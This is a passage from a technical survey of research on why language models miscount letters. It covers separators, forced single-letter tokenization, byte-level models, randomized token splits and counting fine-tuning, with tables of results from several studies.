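The size of these side effects is easiest to see when the model can already see each item, because a separator then cannot improve access. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small open models how often "apple" occurred in a list of ten apples, each a single token. With spaces between the words, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8. With commas, both answered 10. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 with either separator, but on a list of ten different words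 it was right with spaces and wrong with commas.

Each of these results comes from one short list, and the models had to answer immediately, so the size of the effect does not carry over to GPT-4o mini, which wrote out its working. But adding a comma can evidently turn a wrong count into a right one, or the reverse, without revealing any letters. One possible mechanism is an internal counter that uses separators as shortcuts, which Hasani and colleagues found in work cited by Dai and Fan. Counting commas works nearly as well as counting items when the items are identical, but in a mixed string of a's and b's it would give only the string's length.

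Boman calls separated letters "representational aids" and wants testers to describe them that way, because the separators change the text as well as its tokenization.

### Separators as noise

Another objection to separators is that they make text harder to read. Robustness researchers insert stray characters into words to cause errors in models. Following that work, Xu and Ma put dashes, spaces or commas inside ordinary words and found no general gain in counting. A model that fails on "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" may be having trouble with the unusual text rather than with counting.

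The complaint weakens null results more than positive ones. Noise should lower accuracy, so a gain of 54 points occurred despite any noise. When a separator makes no difference, the added noise may have cancelled the benefit of better access to the letters, so the test shows little.

The effect of separators also depends on the original text. The tokens of a familiar word like "strawberry" carry whatever the model has learned about the word's spelling, and separators take those tokens away. Separating a random string of a's and b's with commas loses nothing, because the model doesn't know the string to begin with. This difference could account for part of the conflict between Xu and Ma's result and Zhang and colleagues', though the two studies also differ in their models and prompts.

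A tester can check for noise by asking the model to copy the separated letters without counting them. If it copies them perfectly and then miscounts, the odd format did not stop it from reading the letters. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) examines another possibility, that a model reasoning in writing first rewrites a garbled problem without the noise and then solves the clean version. That would be a good strategy for most tasks, but it could backfire in letter counting, because a model that rewrites "s-t-r-a-w" as "straw" has put the letters back inside tokens.

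### Models that spell the word out themselves

Models can also separate the letters themselves. A model that writes "r-a-s-p-b-e-r-r-y" before it counts can then read back each letter, usually as its own token. Letting a model reason about a word given without separators therefore changes both its access to the letters and its tallying.

A test on newer models shows how much this affects benchmark scores. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) is mainly about how AI agents shop online, but it includes a preliminary experiment on letter counting. Six models answered five questions, 100 times each with the provider's reasoning setting off and 100 times with it on. Three questions, such as how many w's are in "waspbewwy", used invented words so that the models could not rely on a remembered answer. The experimenters also recorded how often the models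 spelled the word out in their visible answers.

| Model | Spelled out, reasoning off (%) | Correct, reasoning off (%) | Correct, reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.4 | 32.6 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2 | 76.8 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 67.8 | 74.0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.0 | 98.6 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

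With reasoning off, the two Claude models still spelled the word out in nearly every answer and made no mistakes, while the two GPT models mostly replied in one short sentence. GPT-5.4 got "waspbewwy" wrong all 100 times with reasoning off and right all 100 times with reasoning on, when it spelled words out in its hidden reasoning.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out the letters and counted those, while GPT-5.4 worked from tokens. A ranking of these models "without reasoning" would therefore put Haiku well above GPT-5.4, but it would mostly reflect how much each model writes in its reply. Testers who want to measure direct counting have to check whether the replies spell out the letters, or limit the reply to a number.

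The experiment covered only six models and five questions, and the pattern is imperfect. GPT-5.4 spelled out the letters far less often than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite but was right slightly more often. When models spell out the letters, they also tend to number them or mark the targets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of visible letters from that of a written tally.

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, come closer to separating letter access from counting skill. They sent letters to seven open models one at a time, each in its own turn of a conversation, then asked which of two target letters had come up more often. The standard version used 40 letters, all of them targets, and the two counts differed by about four. Every letter was visible, and the models did not have to give a number.

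Even so, when the models had to answer at once, they gave the right letter a probability of about 50%, the same as a coin toss. Their answers depended far too heavily on the last few letters. When the models could reason first, they did better and gave early and late letters nearly equal weight. In the reasoning texts the researchers examined, the models recounted the letters, and the reasoning grew longer with the number of letters. This agrees with GPT-4o mini's 7.9% on long quoted strings. Separating the letters is not enough for these models to keep a tally, and written reasoning helps them do more than spell out the letters.

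A model that separates letters itself must also copy them accurately, and models make errors when copying long strings. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested leading models on converting strings into Python lists, which closely resembles separating letters to count them, and on copying strings made from two symbols. The strings in the copying task were 128 to about 4,000 symbols long. All the models became less accurate as the strings grew, and strings with many repeated stretches were especially hard. English words are far shorter, so this limit hardly affects "strawberry", but it does affect benchmarks that use long rows of a few distinct symbols.

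A letter-counting score with reasoning on thus measures whether the system can produce the right number when given room to write, which may well be what users care about. It is a poor measure of what the model can recover directly from its tokens, and an equally poor measure of tallying alone, because a copying error and a counting error lead to the same wrong answer.

Boman suggests a way to separate access to letters from counting skill. The tester inserts a spelling of the word into the model's working, sometimes correct and sometimes with a small error, and compares the resulting answers with those the model gives after its own spelling, after irrelevant text of the same length, and with no working. If supplying the correct spelling fixes the count, the model's own spelling was at fault; otherwise the fault lies in tallying or reporting. A model whose answer does not change when the spelling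 contains an error is probably not using the spelling to count.

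## Splitting the same text into single-letter tokens

Separators make letters visible by adding characters to the text. A tester can also leave the text unchanged and give the model a different sequence of tokens that spells the same word. A tokenizer always splits "strawberry" the same way, but its vocabulary also contains the tokens for other splits, including one for each letter.

| Split | "strawberry" | Tokens |
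|---|---|---|
| Canonical (GPT-4) | str, aw, berry | 3 |
| Random | st, r, aw, ber, ry | 5 |
| Single letters | s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y | 10 |

A ten-letter word has nine gaps between letters, and the word can be split or left joined at each one. If the vocabulary contains every possible piece, there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to split the word, and all of them decode to the same ten letters.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, call splitting the same text into different tokens an unusually clean control because it leaves the wording unchanged, whereas a typo or paraphrase does not. Unlike adding separators, splitting a word into single-letter tokens adds no punctuation and doesn't make the word look like a Python list. But it still lengthens the input and gives the model a sequence that the tokenizer would never have produced in training.

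The method also requires bypassing the tokenizer. Testers can do this with an open model by running it on their own computer and giving it token IDs directly. Companies that sell access to chat models usually accept only text and tokenize it themselves, so outsiders cannot change how it is split. The evidence on single-letter tokens therefore comes from open models, mostly small ones.

### Xu and Ma's case against tokenization

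Xu and Ma used this method in 2024 to test whether tokenization causes counting errors, and their paper appeared in conference proceedings the next year. They drew 500 English words at random and put four kinds of question about them to GPT-4o and eight open chat models of 7 to 16 billion parameters. These are the scores on ordinary text, in percent:

| Task | GPT-4o | Best open model | Worst open model |
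|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of a letter | 82.4 | 60.8 | 27.2 |
| Is this substring in the word? | 87.4 | 73.0 | 50.3 |
| Word length | 92.0 | 74.6 | 26.0 |
| Distinct letters | 89.2 | 70.2 | 4.4 |

Guessing would get half of the substring questions right, so the worst open model had no measurable skill at a task that involves no counting.

Xu and Ma then changed the tokens in two ways. First they altered the words, with ten perturbations such as deleting, swapping or shuffling letters, and with dashes, spaces or commas between the letters. Then they kept the text unchanged and split only the word in question into single-letter tokens. They would treat a noticeable improvement as confirming the tokenization explanation and a similar or lower score as refuting it. No perturbation helped every model, and single-letter tokens generally left scores similar or lowered them. They concluded that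 tokenization does not cause the errors.

Most of the perturbations provide little evidence about hidden letters. Deleting the w from "strawberry", for example, gives "straberry", which a tokenizer will still split into pieces of several letters. Only the separators and the forced split make every letter visible. Although no perturbation helped every model, one may still have helped several.

In the substring task, if only the word being searched was split into single letters, a substring such as "raw" probably still arrived as one token. To find it among the letters, the model would need to know how "raw" is spelled, and the forced split was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

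The letter-occurrence task has a different weakness. A program that always replies "1" would score at least 78%, well above all eight open models and less than five points below GPT-4o. This is because the letter being counted always occurs at least once, and 1.22 times on average. If a share p of the answers are one and the rest are at least two, the average is at least p + 2(1 − p), so p must be at least 0.78.

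Llama 3 8B got 65.4% of these questions wrong. At most 22% of the questions have an answer above one, so in at least 43% of all the questions, the letter occurs once and Llama still gave a wrong number. For example, it answered that "confusable" has two a's. Trouble keeping a running count is unlikely to cause such errors. The model may have misread the letters, or the phrase "How many a's" may have biased it toward answers above one. Llama's score ranged from 22.4% to 55.4% across five rephrasings of the question, so this test is poorly suited to detecting a modest effect of tokenization.

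### Other explanations, and the effect of reasoning

Xu and Ma also tested the idea that models have seen too little text spelled out letter by letter. They gave the models film reviews and other short texts split into separate characters and asked about the sentiment. Accuracy fell only slightly and stayed well above guessing, which they took as proof that models can reason about characters.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models science and common-sense questions in single-letter tokens and compared the models' internal states with the embeddings of whole tokens. Many of the original tokens reappeared inside the models, up to 97% of them in Google's Gemma 2 9B and about 54% in Qwen2.5 7B on one set of questions. When the researchers erased these rebuilt words from the early layers onward,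 accuracy dropped sharply. A model can therefore judge the sentiment of a spelled-out review by putting the words back together, without reasoning about letters, so sentiment scores are weak evidence about letter counting.

The third idea, from Yehudai and colleagues' work on crowded embeddings, predicts that letters are harder to count in words with more distinct letters. Xu and Ma tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 on four sets of 500 words, holding either the length or the number of distinct letters fixed. The number of distinct letters made no clear difference, but accuracy fell in words longer than about ten letters. The null result doesn't contradict the theorem, because no word has nearly enough distinct letters to crowd a large model's embeddings. The drop in longer words is consistent with trouble accessing the letters or trouble tallying them, since length makes both harder.

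Models further trained on mathematics, theorem proving or programming also counted no better than general ones when they answered in ordinary language. The programming models solved the tasks perfectly when they wrote Python code and the researchers ran it. They evidently interpreted the questions correctly, but the code replaced both letter access and counting, because Python stores a word as a sequence of characters and does the tallying itself.

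Fine-tuning Llama 3 on 10,000 letter-occurrence questions with worked answers raised its score on that task from 34.6% to 70.4%, still below the score from always answering "1". The improvement did not carry over to the distinct-letters task, where its score fell from 57.8% to 35.0%.

Four reasoning methods did raise scores across the tasks: a plain chain of thought, a majority vote over several chains, self-criticism and a search through branching lines of thought. GPT-4o came close to 100%. Xu and Ma, who tested these methods, concluded that the models already have the necessary knowledge and only need to reason before they respond.

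That conclusion is compatible with the explanation they rejected. When Llama 3 reasoned about "confusable", it first wrote c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e, which made the letters visible, and then correctly found one a. One would expect this improvement if hidden letters were the problem.

Two other printed answers do point to a separate weakness in counting, because the model wrote out the right letters and still miscounted them. In one, it spelled "Missourianism" correctly but gave its length as 12 instead of 13. In the other, it listed the five letters of "mutch" but then reported four distinct letters, leaving out the h.

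### Broken tokens

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how well models perform on unfamiliar splits in general. They tested three instruction-tuned models (models trained to answer requests after their initial training on text) on 20 benchmarks, splitting the whole prompt, not just one word, into canonical, random or single-letter tokens. "Retained" is the average percentage of its normal score that a model kept, and the last two columns are for CUTE, the benchmark that mixes character and word tasks.

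| Model | Retained, random split | Retained, single letters | CUTE, canonical | CUTE, change with single letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4 | 90.8 | 70.0 | −8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 79.4 | 68.0 | −15.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 | 55.3 | −5.7 |

The three models did far better than one might expect, given that they had trained only on canonical tokens. All three still lost some performance, and finer splits generally caused larger losses.

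Zheng and colleagues then looked for tasks, including letter counting, where splitting the text differently might help. They took strings of five to ten characters that are single tokens in Llama's vocabulary and asked how many times the most common letter in each string occurred. Llama 3.1 8B answered 66.5% of the 1,001 questions correctly with canonical tokens and 73.5% with single-letter tokens. This seven-point gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from only one model.

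This design gives hidden letters the best chance to affect the answers, because a single-token string hides all its letters. Even so, about a quarter of the answers were still wrong when every letter was visible. Those errors must come from something other than the canonical split, such as tallying, reporting or trouble with the unusual input.

A model that reads text from an image avoids the unusual token sequence. *See the Text* (2025) gave 5,000 letter-counting questions to Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small model that accepts text and images. Its accuracy was 58.0% on text and 63.8% on images of the same text. The gain is similar to Llama's, but reading from an image can introduce other errors.

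Llama 3.1 8B thus gained seven points on counting but lost 15.3 on CUTE. The CUTE figure is an average that includes some tasks about moving whole words. Seeing individual letters doesn't help with those tasks, so nothing offsets the harm from the unfamiliar split. The average therefore doesn't show whether scores on the letter tasks improved.

Access to letters also probably does not explain all of the counting gain. Single-letter tokens raised Llama's score on a task that hardly depends on spelling, choosing the right description of a piece of code, from 68.6% to 82.9%. That was twice the gain on counting. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model gets more direct cues from the characters. Another possibility is that more tokens give the model more room for computation, which could help with counting too.

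Their arithmetic test shows that the way a number is split can affect accuracy without making its individual digits more visible. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of long numbers in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, which is still four tokens, but the breaks fall where the thousands separators would go. That change alone raised accuracy on addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%.

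### Why base models fail

Some kinds of model handle unusual splits better than others. *Base models*, which have only learned to continue text, produced gibberish when prompts were split into single-letter tokens. One base model's response to a recipe request began "I aam glade tio hear". The gibberish was sometimes still relevant to the question, so the model had extracted at least part of the question's meaning.

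Zheng and colleagues traced the tolerance to the first stage of instruction tuning, in which models learn from sample requests and responses. When they ran this stage without the markers that separate a request from its response, the resulting model could not write properly after single-letter input.

They explain this by how models perceive the input. Llama's base and instruction-tuned versions could both repeat a word given in single-letter tokens more than 90% of the time. But given a choice between that word and a real misspelling, such as "farmer" in single letters and "farme" in normal tokens, the base version picked out the misspelling 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 55.8%, both close to chance. Both versions apparently mistake the unusual split for bad spelling. A base model continues in the same style, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently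 even when the request is badly written.

Single-letter tokens therefore do not guarantee access to letters. A model that reads f, a, r, m, e, r accurately should be able to detect that no letter is missing. If it processes the letters as a misspelling of a familiar word, it may count the letters of the wrong string. A base model's failure on a counting test with forced single-letter tokens would provide almost no evidence about whether ordinary tokens hide letters, because the model may fail to write any sensible answer. Xu and Ma avoided that problem by using chat models, but confusion with misspellings could still have affected their results.

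### Does "no improvement" rule out tokenization?

Xu and Ma's inference holds only if the forced split does nothing except reveal letters. Any drop in accuracy caused by the unfamiliar split could cancel the benefit, as could the noise that separators add in the other method.

A hypothetical model has access to the letters it needs in 80% of words, and it tallies and reports correctly in half of those. Its score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Single-letter tokens raise access to 100%, but if the unfamiliar input also lowers its accuracy at tallying and reporting from 50% to 40%, the new score is 1 × 0.4 = 40%. The score is the same even though the model previously lacked access to the letters it needed in 20% of words.

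A loss of a fifth is realistic for some models, as Llama 3.1 8B lost about that much on average across the 20 benchmarks. But the loss varies widely between models. On a set of school science questions, Yang and colleagues measured a loss of 2.3 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 24.5 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 58.4 for Mistral 7B v0.1. Xu and Ma tested a later version of that Mistral model, along with several other models of its generation.

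The performance loss from re-splitting also appears to shrink with training but not disappear. Jain and colleagues compared OLMo 2 7B's internal states on canonical and re-split versions of the same programming problems throughout its training. In most layers, the states moved closer together but never coincided. The finished model still failed more often on the re-split problems.

These figures probably overstate how much the unusual split hurt accuracy in Xu and Ma's experiment, where it affected only one word in the prompt, although that word mattered most. Neither Xu and Ma nor Zheng and colleagues measured this effect for letter counting itself. One could measure it by having a model count the words in a list, first with canonical tokens and then with every word split into single letters. Seeing the letters doesn't help a model count words, so any drop in accuracy would come from the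 split.

Weak tallying can also hide a benefit, as it probably did when GPT-4o mini answered directly on long strings. It does not explain the results on the substring questions, which require no tally. The intact substring or the unusual split is a more plausible explanation for those.

Sample size also matters. With the 500 words in Xu and Ma's test and a score of about 40%, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of roughly three points if the two sets of errors are independent, so a gain of six points would barely stand out from chance. Zheng and colleagues found a gain of seven points with twice as many questions. A gain of that size could have looked like no improvement in Xu and Ma's test, so the two results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them.

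### Small gains on words, large gains on strings

Researchers disagree about whether tokenization limits counting. Zhang and colleagues call it a critical bottleneck, after finding that separators produced gains of more than 50 points. Xu and Ma say the tokenization explanation has been refuted. Fu and colleagues also conclude that tokenization has no fundamental role, though they analyzed error patterns instead of altering tokens. The experiments differ in several ways, and only some of those differences have been tested.

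The best-tested difference between the studies is whether the model wrote out its count. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, separators helped GPT-4o mini far more on strings of 20 letters or more when it kept a written count than when it answered directly. Xu and Ma examined single-letter tokens and reasoning separately. Their test of single-letter tokens used an ordinary question and didn't tell the model to keep a count, so it lacked the condition under which separating the letters had helped most.

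This cannot be the whole explanation, however, because commas nearly doubled the accuracy of GPT-4o mini's direct answers on strings of 10–20 letters. The words Xu and Ma tested were even shorter, averaging about nine letters. If direct answers were the only obstacle, their models should have improved too.

The type of text may also affect how much visible letters help. If knowledge of familiar spellings matters, they should help less with words than with random strings. Researchers have tested this on reversing text but not on counting. In the follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini reversed inputs of 5–10 letters with ordinary step-by-step working. Presenting the letters as a list added 24.0 points for random strings, 17.4 for words and 12.4 for frequent words, as expected. But with explicit instructions for each step and inputs of 10–15 letters, the gains were 21.1, 22.9 and 22.9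 points, respectively. Familiar spelling may reduce the benefit of visible letters, but apparently not under all conditions.

Strings also contain more tokens, so access errors have more chances to occur. If a model recovers what it needs from each token with probability 0.97, it makes no access errors on 91% of three-token words, but on only 69% of 12-token strings. Perfect access could then add at most nine percentage points for the words and 31 for the strings. This prediction follows from the simple formula for combining steps, and nobody has tested it by varying the number of tokens while holding the count fixed.

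Differences between the models may explain the different results, but this is mostly conjecture. The large gains come from commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the null result from forcing single-letter tokens comes from small open models. Zhang and colleagues left out open models such as Llama and Mistral partly because they followed instructions less well in early trials. A model that cannot follow a counting procedure will gain little from seeing the letters. Yang and colleagues found that larger models in a family tolerate single-letter tokens better, which also suggests that the choice of model matters, but they tested question answering, not counting.

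The two methods of revealing letters are not equivalent, because models are trained on many lists with commas but on hardly any words split into single-letter tokens without separators. Running both methods on the same open model, with the same words and random strings, and with and without written working, would show how much each difference matters. Xu and Ma tried both methods on the same words, and neither gave a general gain. This suggests that the choice of method is not the main reason for their null result. The words, the models and the lack of a written count are likelier reasons.

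## Changing the training: byte-level models, varied tokenizers and letter-counting practice

Separators and forced splits give a trained model text in a form that was rare or absent in its training data, so their effect on accuracy combines the benefit of access to letters with the harm from unusual input. Researchers can avoid that harm by changing the training. Some have built models that read bytes from the start, some have varied the token splits during training, and others have trained ordinary models on letter questions.

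Much of this work measures spelling, containment and editing rather than counting, because it uses CUTE, the benchmark that pairs character tasks with word tasks.

### What CUTE asks

CUTE has 14 kinds of question. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *STOCHASTOK*, give an example of each, and these are the eight that concern letters:

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Spell out "there" | t h e r e |
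| Inverse spelling | Write the word spelled t h e r e | there |
| Containment | Is there a c in "there"? | No |
| Similar spelling | Is "glad" or "apply" closer in spelling to "happy"? | apply |
| Insertion | Add b after every e in "there" | thebreb |
| Deletion | Delete every e in "there" | thr |
| Substitution | Replace every e with a in "there" | thara |
| Swapping | Swap t and r in "there" | rhete |

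The other six are versions for whole words, such as deleting every "the" from "the sky is blue".

Deletion is the task closest to counting, because both require a model to find every instance of a letter. But deletion doesn't require it to keep a total, so a high deletion score is good evidence that the model can access the letters inside tokens, but not that it can tally them.

### A byte model and its subword twin

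Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison in *Byte Language Models*. They trained pairs of models at five sizes, from 200 million to 3 billion parameters. One model in each pair read bytes, and the other, a *subword model*, read ordinary tokens averaging about 4.6 bytes each. Both had the same basic design and number of layers, and trained on the same collection of text for the same number of updates. Fine-tuning for both then included CUTE-style exercises.

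At 3 billion parameters, the byte model scored 99.9% on CUTE and the subword model 80.8%. That average understates the difference, because it includes tasks on whole words and on random strings, which the subword model handled well. These are the 3-billion-parameter models' scores on five tasks, in percent:

| Task | Subword, whole words | Subword, letters in random strings | Subword, letters in real words | Byte, letters in real words |
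|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 100 | 100 | 78.6 | 100 |
| Insertion | 98.7 | 95.1 | 31.5 | 99.8 |
| Deletion | 98.1 | 99.0 | 41.1 | 100 |
| Substitution | 99.4 | 94.8 | 32.0 | 100 |
| Swapping | 98.8 | 89.5 | 18.0 | 100 |

(The researchers rescaled containment so that guessing scores zero. On that scale 78.6 means 89.3% of answers were right.)

The three subword columns are informative on their own because they all describe one model. It could delete a word from a sentence and a letter from a random string, so it could follow the instruction. Yet its accuracy at deleting letters fell from 99.0% on random strings to 41.1% on real words. The likely reason is that a string like "bdj" contains few letter pairs common enough for the tokenizer to have merged, so most of its letters arrive as separate tokens, while a real word arrives in larger pieces. The strings may also be shorter than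 the words, as "bdj" is than most, but length alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, cite an earlier finding that ordinary language models score close to 100% on the Amharic part of EXECUTE, the multilingual version of CUTE, despite having seen hardly any Amharic. Tokenizers typically have no merges for the Amharic script, so these models read it byte by byte, which Edman and Fraser offer as one possible reason for the high scores.

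Wang and colleagues' byte and subword models were not perfectly matched. The byte models received extra embeddings for groups of five to eight bytes. For the first 30% of training, they also processed bytes in averaged groups of four, which covers 1.9 times as much text for the same number of training tokens. They also did more computation, because the same text takes up over four times as many positions in bytes as in subwords.

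Extra computation helps with general text prediction. When the researchers ran a subword model's layers four times, that closed most of the gap to the byte model. But extra computation is a poor explanation for the gap on letters. The smallest byte model, with 200 million parameters, scored 99.2% on CUTE, while a subword model with 3 billion parameters scored 80.8%. The byte model does far less computation on a given text, even though it has 4.6 times as many positions to process.

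Byte-level input and practice can together give a model nearly perfect access to letters. If the 3-billion-parameter byte model miscounted the r's in "strawberry", the error would probably come from tallying the letters or reporting the total. CUTE scores can't show how often such errors happen.

### Why visible bytes are not enough

Other byte-level models do much worse. In *From Bytes to Ideas*, Videau, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2025) compared AU-Net, which reads bytes and pools them into words, with a subword model. Both had seven to eight billion parameters and trained on the same text. When asked whether a word contains a given letter, AU-Net was right 59.8% of the time and the subword model 66.7%, where guessing gives 50%.

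AU-Net also did worse when asked whether a sentence contains a word, at 61.3% against 69.9%. That question requires no knowledge of letters, so the model seems to have difficulty with containment questions in general.

AU-Net spelled words correctly 97.3% of the time but deleted a letter correctly only 22.3% of the time. A model that can write "t h e r e" has the letters it needs to delete each "e" and write "thr", so AU-Net had access to the letters but mostly couldn't use them for deletion. The subword model showed the same pattern, scoring 91.5% on spelling and 16.4% on deletion. Unlike Wang and colleagues' models, these two were not fine-tuned on CUTE-style exercises and got at most a few examples in the prompt.

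In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such exercises. They converted Olmo 3 7B, an open subword model, into a byte-level model called Bolmo. Their training data included about 75 million tokens of exercises in spelling, reversing and editing words, or 0.04% of the total. None of the exercise words appeared in the CUTE test. As a control, they trained the original subword model further on the same data.

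| Model | CUTE | EXECUTE |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 56.9 | 55.1 |
| Olmo 3, trained further on the same data | 72.9 | 69.2 |
| Bolmo (bytes and the same data) | 78.6 | 71.6 |

Bolmo gained 21.7 points on CUTE, and Olmo 3 gained 16.0 from the same training data without any change to its tokens. That data lowered Olmo 3's scores on most other benchmarks, so its CUTE gain almost certainly came from the exercises in the data rather than from general improvement. The exercises were all in English, but scores also rose on the multilingual EXECUTE, which suggests that the exercises taught more than the spelling of particular words.

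Bytes added the remaining 5.7 points once the model had practised. Without practice, bytes would probably have added little, because Minixhofer and colleagues observed that byte-level models did not otherwise pick up this knowledge in such a short training run. Three other byte-level models, all trained from scratch, scored between 50.8% and 54.2% on CUTE, below the unmodified Olmo 3. The paper suggests that Olmo 3 did better because it probably trained on much more text and learned spelling that way.

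A model can read every letter and still be bad at tasks about letters, because predicting text rewards it mainly for working out which word is coming, and individual letters matter little once it has recognized the word. Wang and colleagues found that their 1-billion-parameter byte model had formed word-like units of its own, in effect rebuilding something like tokens. When it copied a phrase, its middle layers attended mostly to a few positions near the ends of words, even after the researchers had removed all the spaces. Performance on several tasks hardly changed when they forced seven of the model's 28 layers to work on averages over groups of about four bytes.

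AU-Net and Bolmo have word-like units by design. In Bolmo, one small layer reads the bytes and groups them into patches, the large model inherited from Olmo 3 processes the patches, and four small layers turn the result back into bytes. The first stage of the conversion froze the large model and trained the small layers to reproduce the vectors it used to receive from tokens. A version with about one billion parameters then scored 28.8% on CUTE, against 27.5% for the subword model it came from, so reading bytes made almost no difference while the large model still received the equivalent of tokens. After the second stage, which trained the whole model, it scored 60.0%.

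### Where the letters have to stay visible

Edman, who also co-wrote CUTE, and Fraser tested this by training small models from scratch and varying which layers worked on bytes and which only on words. They also varied the two parts of each layer separately, so that attention could work on bytes while the feed-forward part (the MLP) worked on words, or the reverse.

After general training, they gave each model CUTE exercises in two ways. One was a diet of nothing but exercises, 500 for each task. The other mixed the exercises into general text, where they made up 1% of the data. These are the CUTE scores of the 12-layer models, in percent:

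| What works on bytes | Exercises only | Exercises mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 layers | 94.0 | 31.2 |
| First three and last three layers | 37.8 | 15.1 |
| First and last layers | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| First and last layers, plus attention in the other ten | 64.0 | 23.9 |
| First and last layers, plus feed-forward parts in the other ten | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| None (subword model) | 35.5 | 23.1 |

The model with bytes only in its first and last layers read and wrote every letter, yet it still scored zero after training on exercises alone. The subword model did much better. Applying attention to bytes throughout the model raised the score to 64.0%, but making the same change to the feed-forward parts barely helped.

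That makes sense, because only attention moves information between positions, and editing a word requires finding particular letters and copying them to the output. Counting probably also requires attention to individual letters, because a head that counts by averaging needs letters to average over, and attention restricted to words can't access them. This is a prediction, since Edman and Fraser tested editing and spelling, not counting.

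The evidence on where to put the byte layers is less clear. In 12-layer models with six word-level layers, trained only on exercises, placing most of the byte layers after the word layers gave 78.5%, and placing most of them before gave 16.6%. In 24-layer models the gap was smaller, with 96.3% for after and 91.7% for before. When the exercises were mixed into general text, placing most of them before did better, with 51.2% against 30.5%. Adding more byte layers helped more consistently than putting them in a particular place.

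Practice mattered even for models that worked on bytes throughout. The 24-layer version scored 97.5% when trained only on exercises and 55.8% when the exercises were mixed with other data. Edman and Fraser say Bolmo didn't score higher because exercises made up only a tiny share of its training data.

These results largely reconcile the conflicting scores. Wang and colleagues' models processed bytes in every layer and were fine-tuned with exercises, and they reached nearly 100%. Bolmo was also trained on exercises but did most of its processing on patches, and it reached 78.6%. AU-Net, which worked mostly on words and had no such fine-tuning, averaged 42.7% on the letter tasks. The averages cover somewhat different sets of tasks, but that alone is unlikely to explain such large differences.

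Testers therefore cannot assume that a byte-level model has perfect access to letters. Before using one as a control in a counting benchmark, they should check that it can find and edit letters.

### Learning spelling through ordinary tokens

A subword model can also learn what its tokens contain if it sees the same words cut up in different ways. Sims and colleagues do this with a small change to the training text:

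1. Tokenize the text as usual.
2. Pick a token at random. If two shorter tokens in the vocabulary spell the same string, replace it with that pair, so that "hug" becomes "h" and "ug", or "hu" and "g".
3. Repeat this for a number of steps equal to about a tenth of the number of tokens.

The training data then contains "hug" sometimes as one token and sometimes as several, in the same kinds of sentence, so the model can learn that the token and its parts stand for the same string.

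Sims and colleagues trained one model of 50 million parameters this way and another with ordinary tokens. They then fine-tuned both on six types of word puzzle, using ordinary tokens. The first model quickly reached near-perfect accuracy, while the second never got close. The letters stayed hidden during the test, unlike in the experiments that supply single-letter tokens at run time, so the first model's advantage must come from what it had learned about its tokens.

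The method also worked on models that had already finished training. After 2,000 more steps with random splits, an ordinary 50-million-parameter model could learn the puzzles almost perfectly, but the same number of steps with ordinary tokens did not have this effect. GPT-2 also improved greatly after 7,000 steps with random splits. All of these models are very small by current standards.

One of the six puzzles comes close to counting. The model has to pick, for example, which of "reason", "step", "continent" and "their" has the most n's. Accuracy was near perfect across all six types, so the model must have answered most of these questions correctly. However, it can choose the right word without working out the exact number. In the example, two of the options have no n, so the model only has to determine that "continent" has more than "reason". Success therefore requires access to letters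 but not an exact count, and small transformers likewise learn to compare counts more readily than to report them.

Without such help, subword models learn spelling slowly. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, 2025) used 19 synthetic tasks that isolate reasoning about characters and found that these abilities appear suddenly and only late in training. The researchers explain this with percolation theory, which describes how scattered links join into one connected network when there are enough of them. On their account, learning which characters a token contains is much like learning any other common knowledge.

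This fits the suggestion that Olmo 3 beat several byte-level models because of how much training it had. It also complicates comparing models by their letter-counting scores, because a model's score may jump when it learns spelling, even if its counting skill hasn't changed.

Wang and colleagues' subword models showed no such jump. Their accuracy at spelling real words rose steadily with size, from 51.7% for the smallest to 81.8% for the largest. But these are results from five different models at the end of their training, so a sudden change within one training run could easily go unseen.

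### Practice at counting one letter

The most direct way to improve a letter-counting score is to train on letter counting. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 7,790 English words paired with the number of r's in each. They then tested it on 7,790 other words, and repeated the experiment with a and with m. These are the failure rates on the test words, in percent:

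| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Fine-tuned on r | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| Fine-tuned on a | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Fine-tuned on m | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

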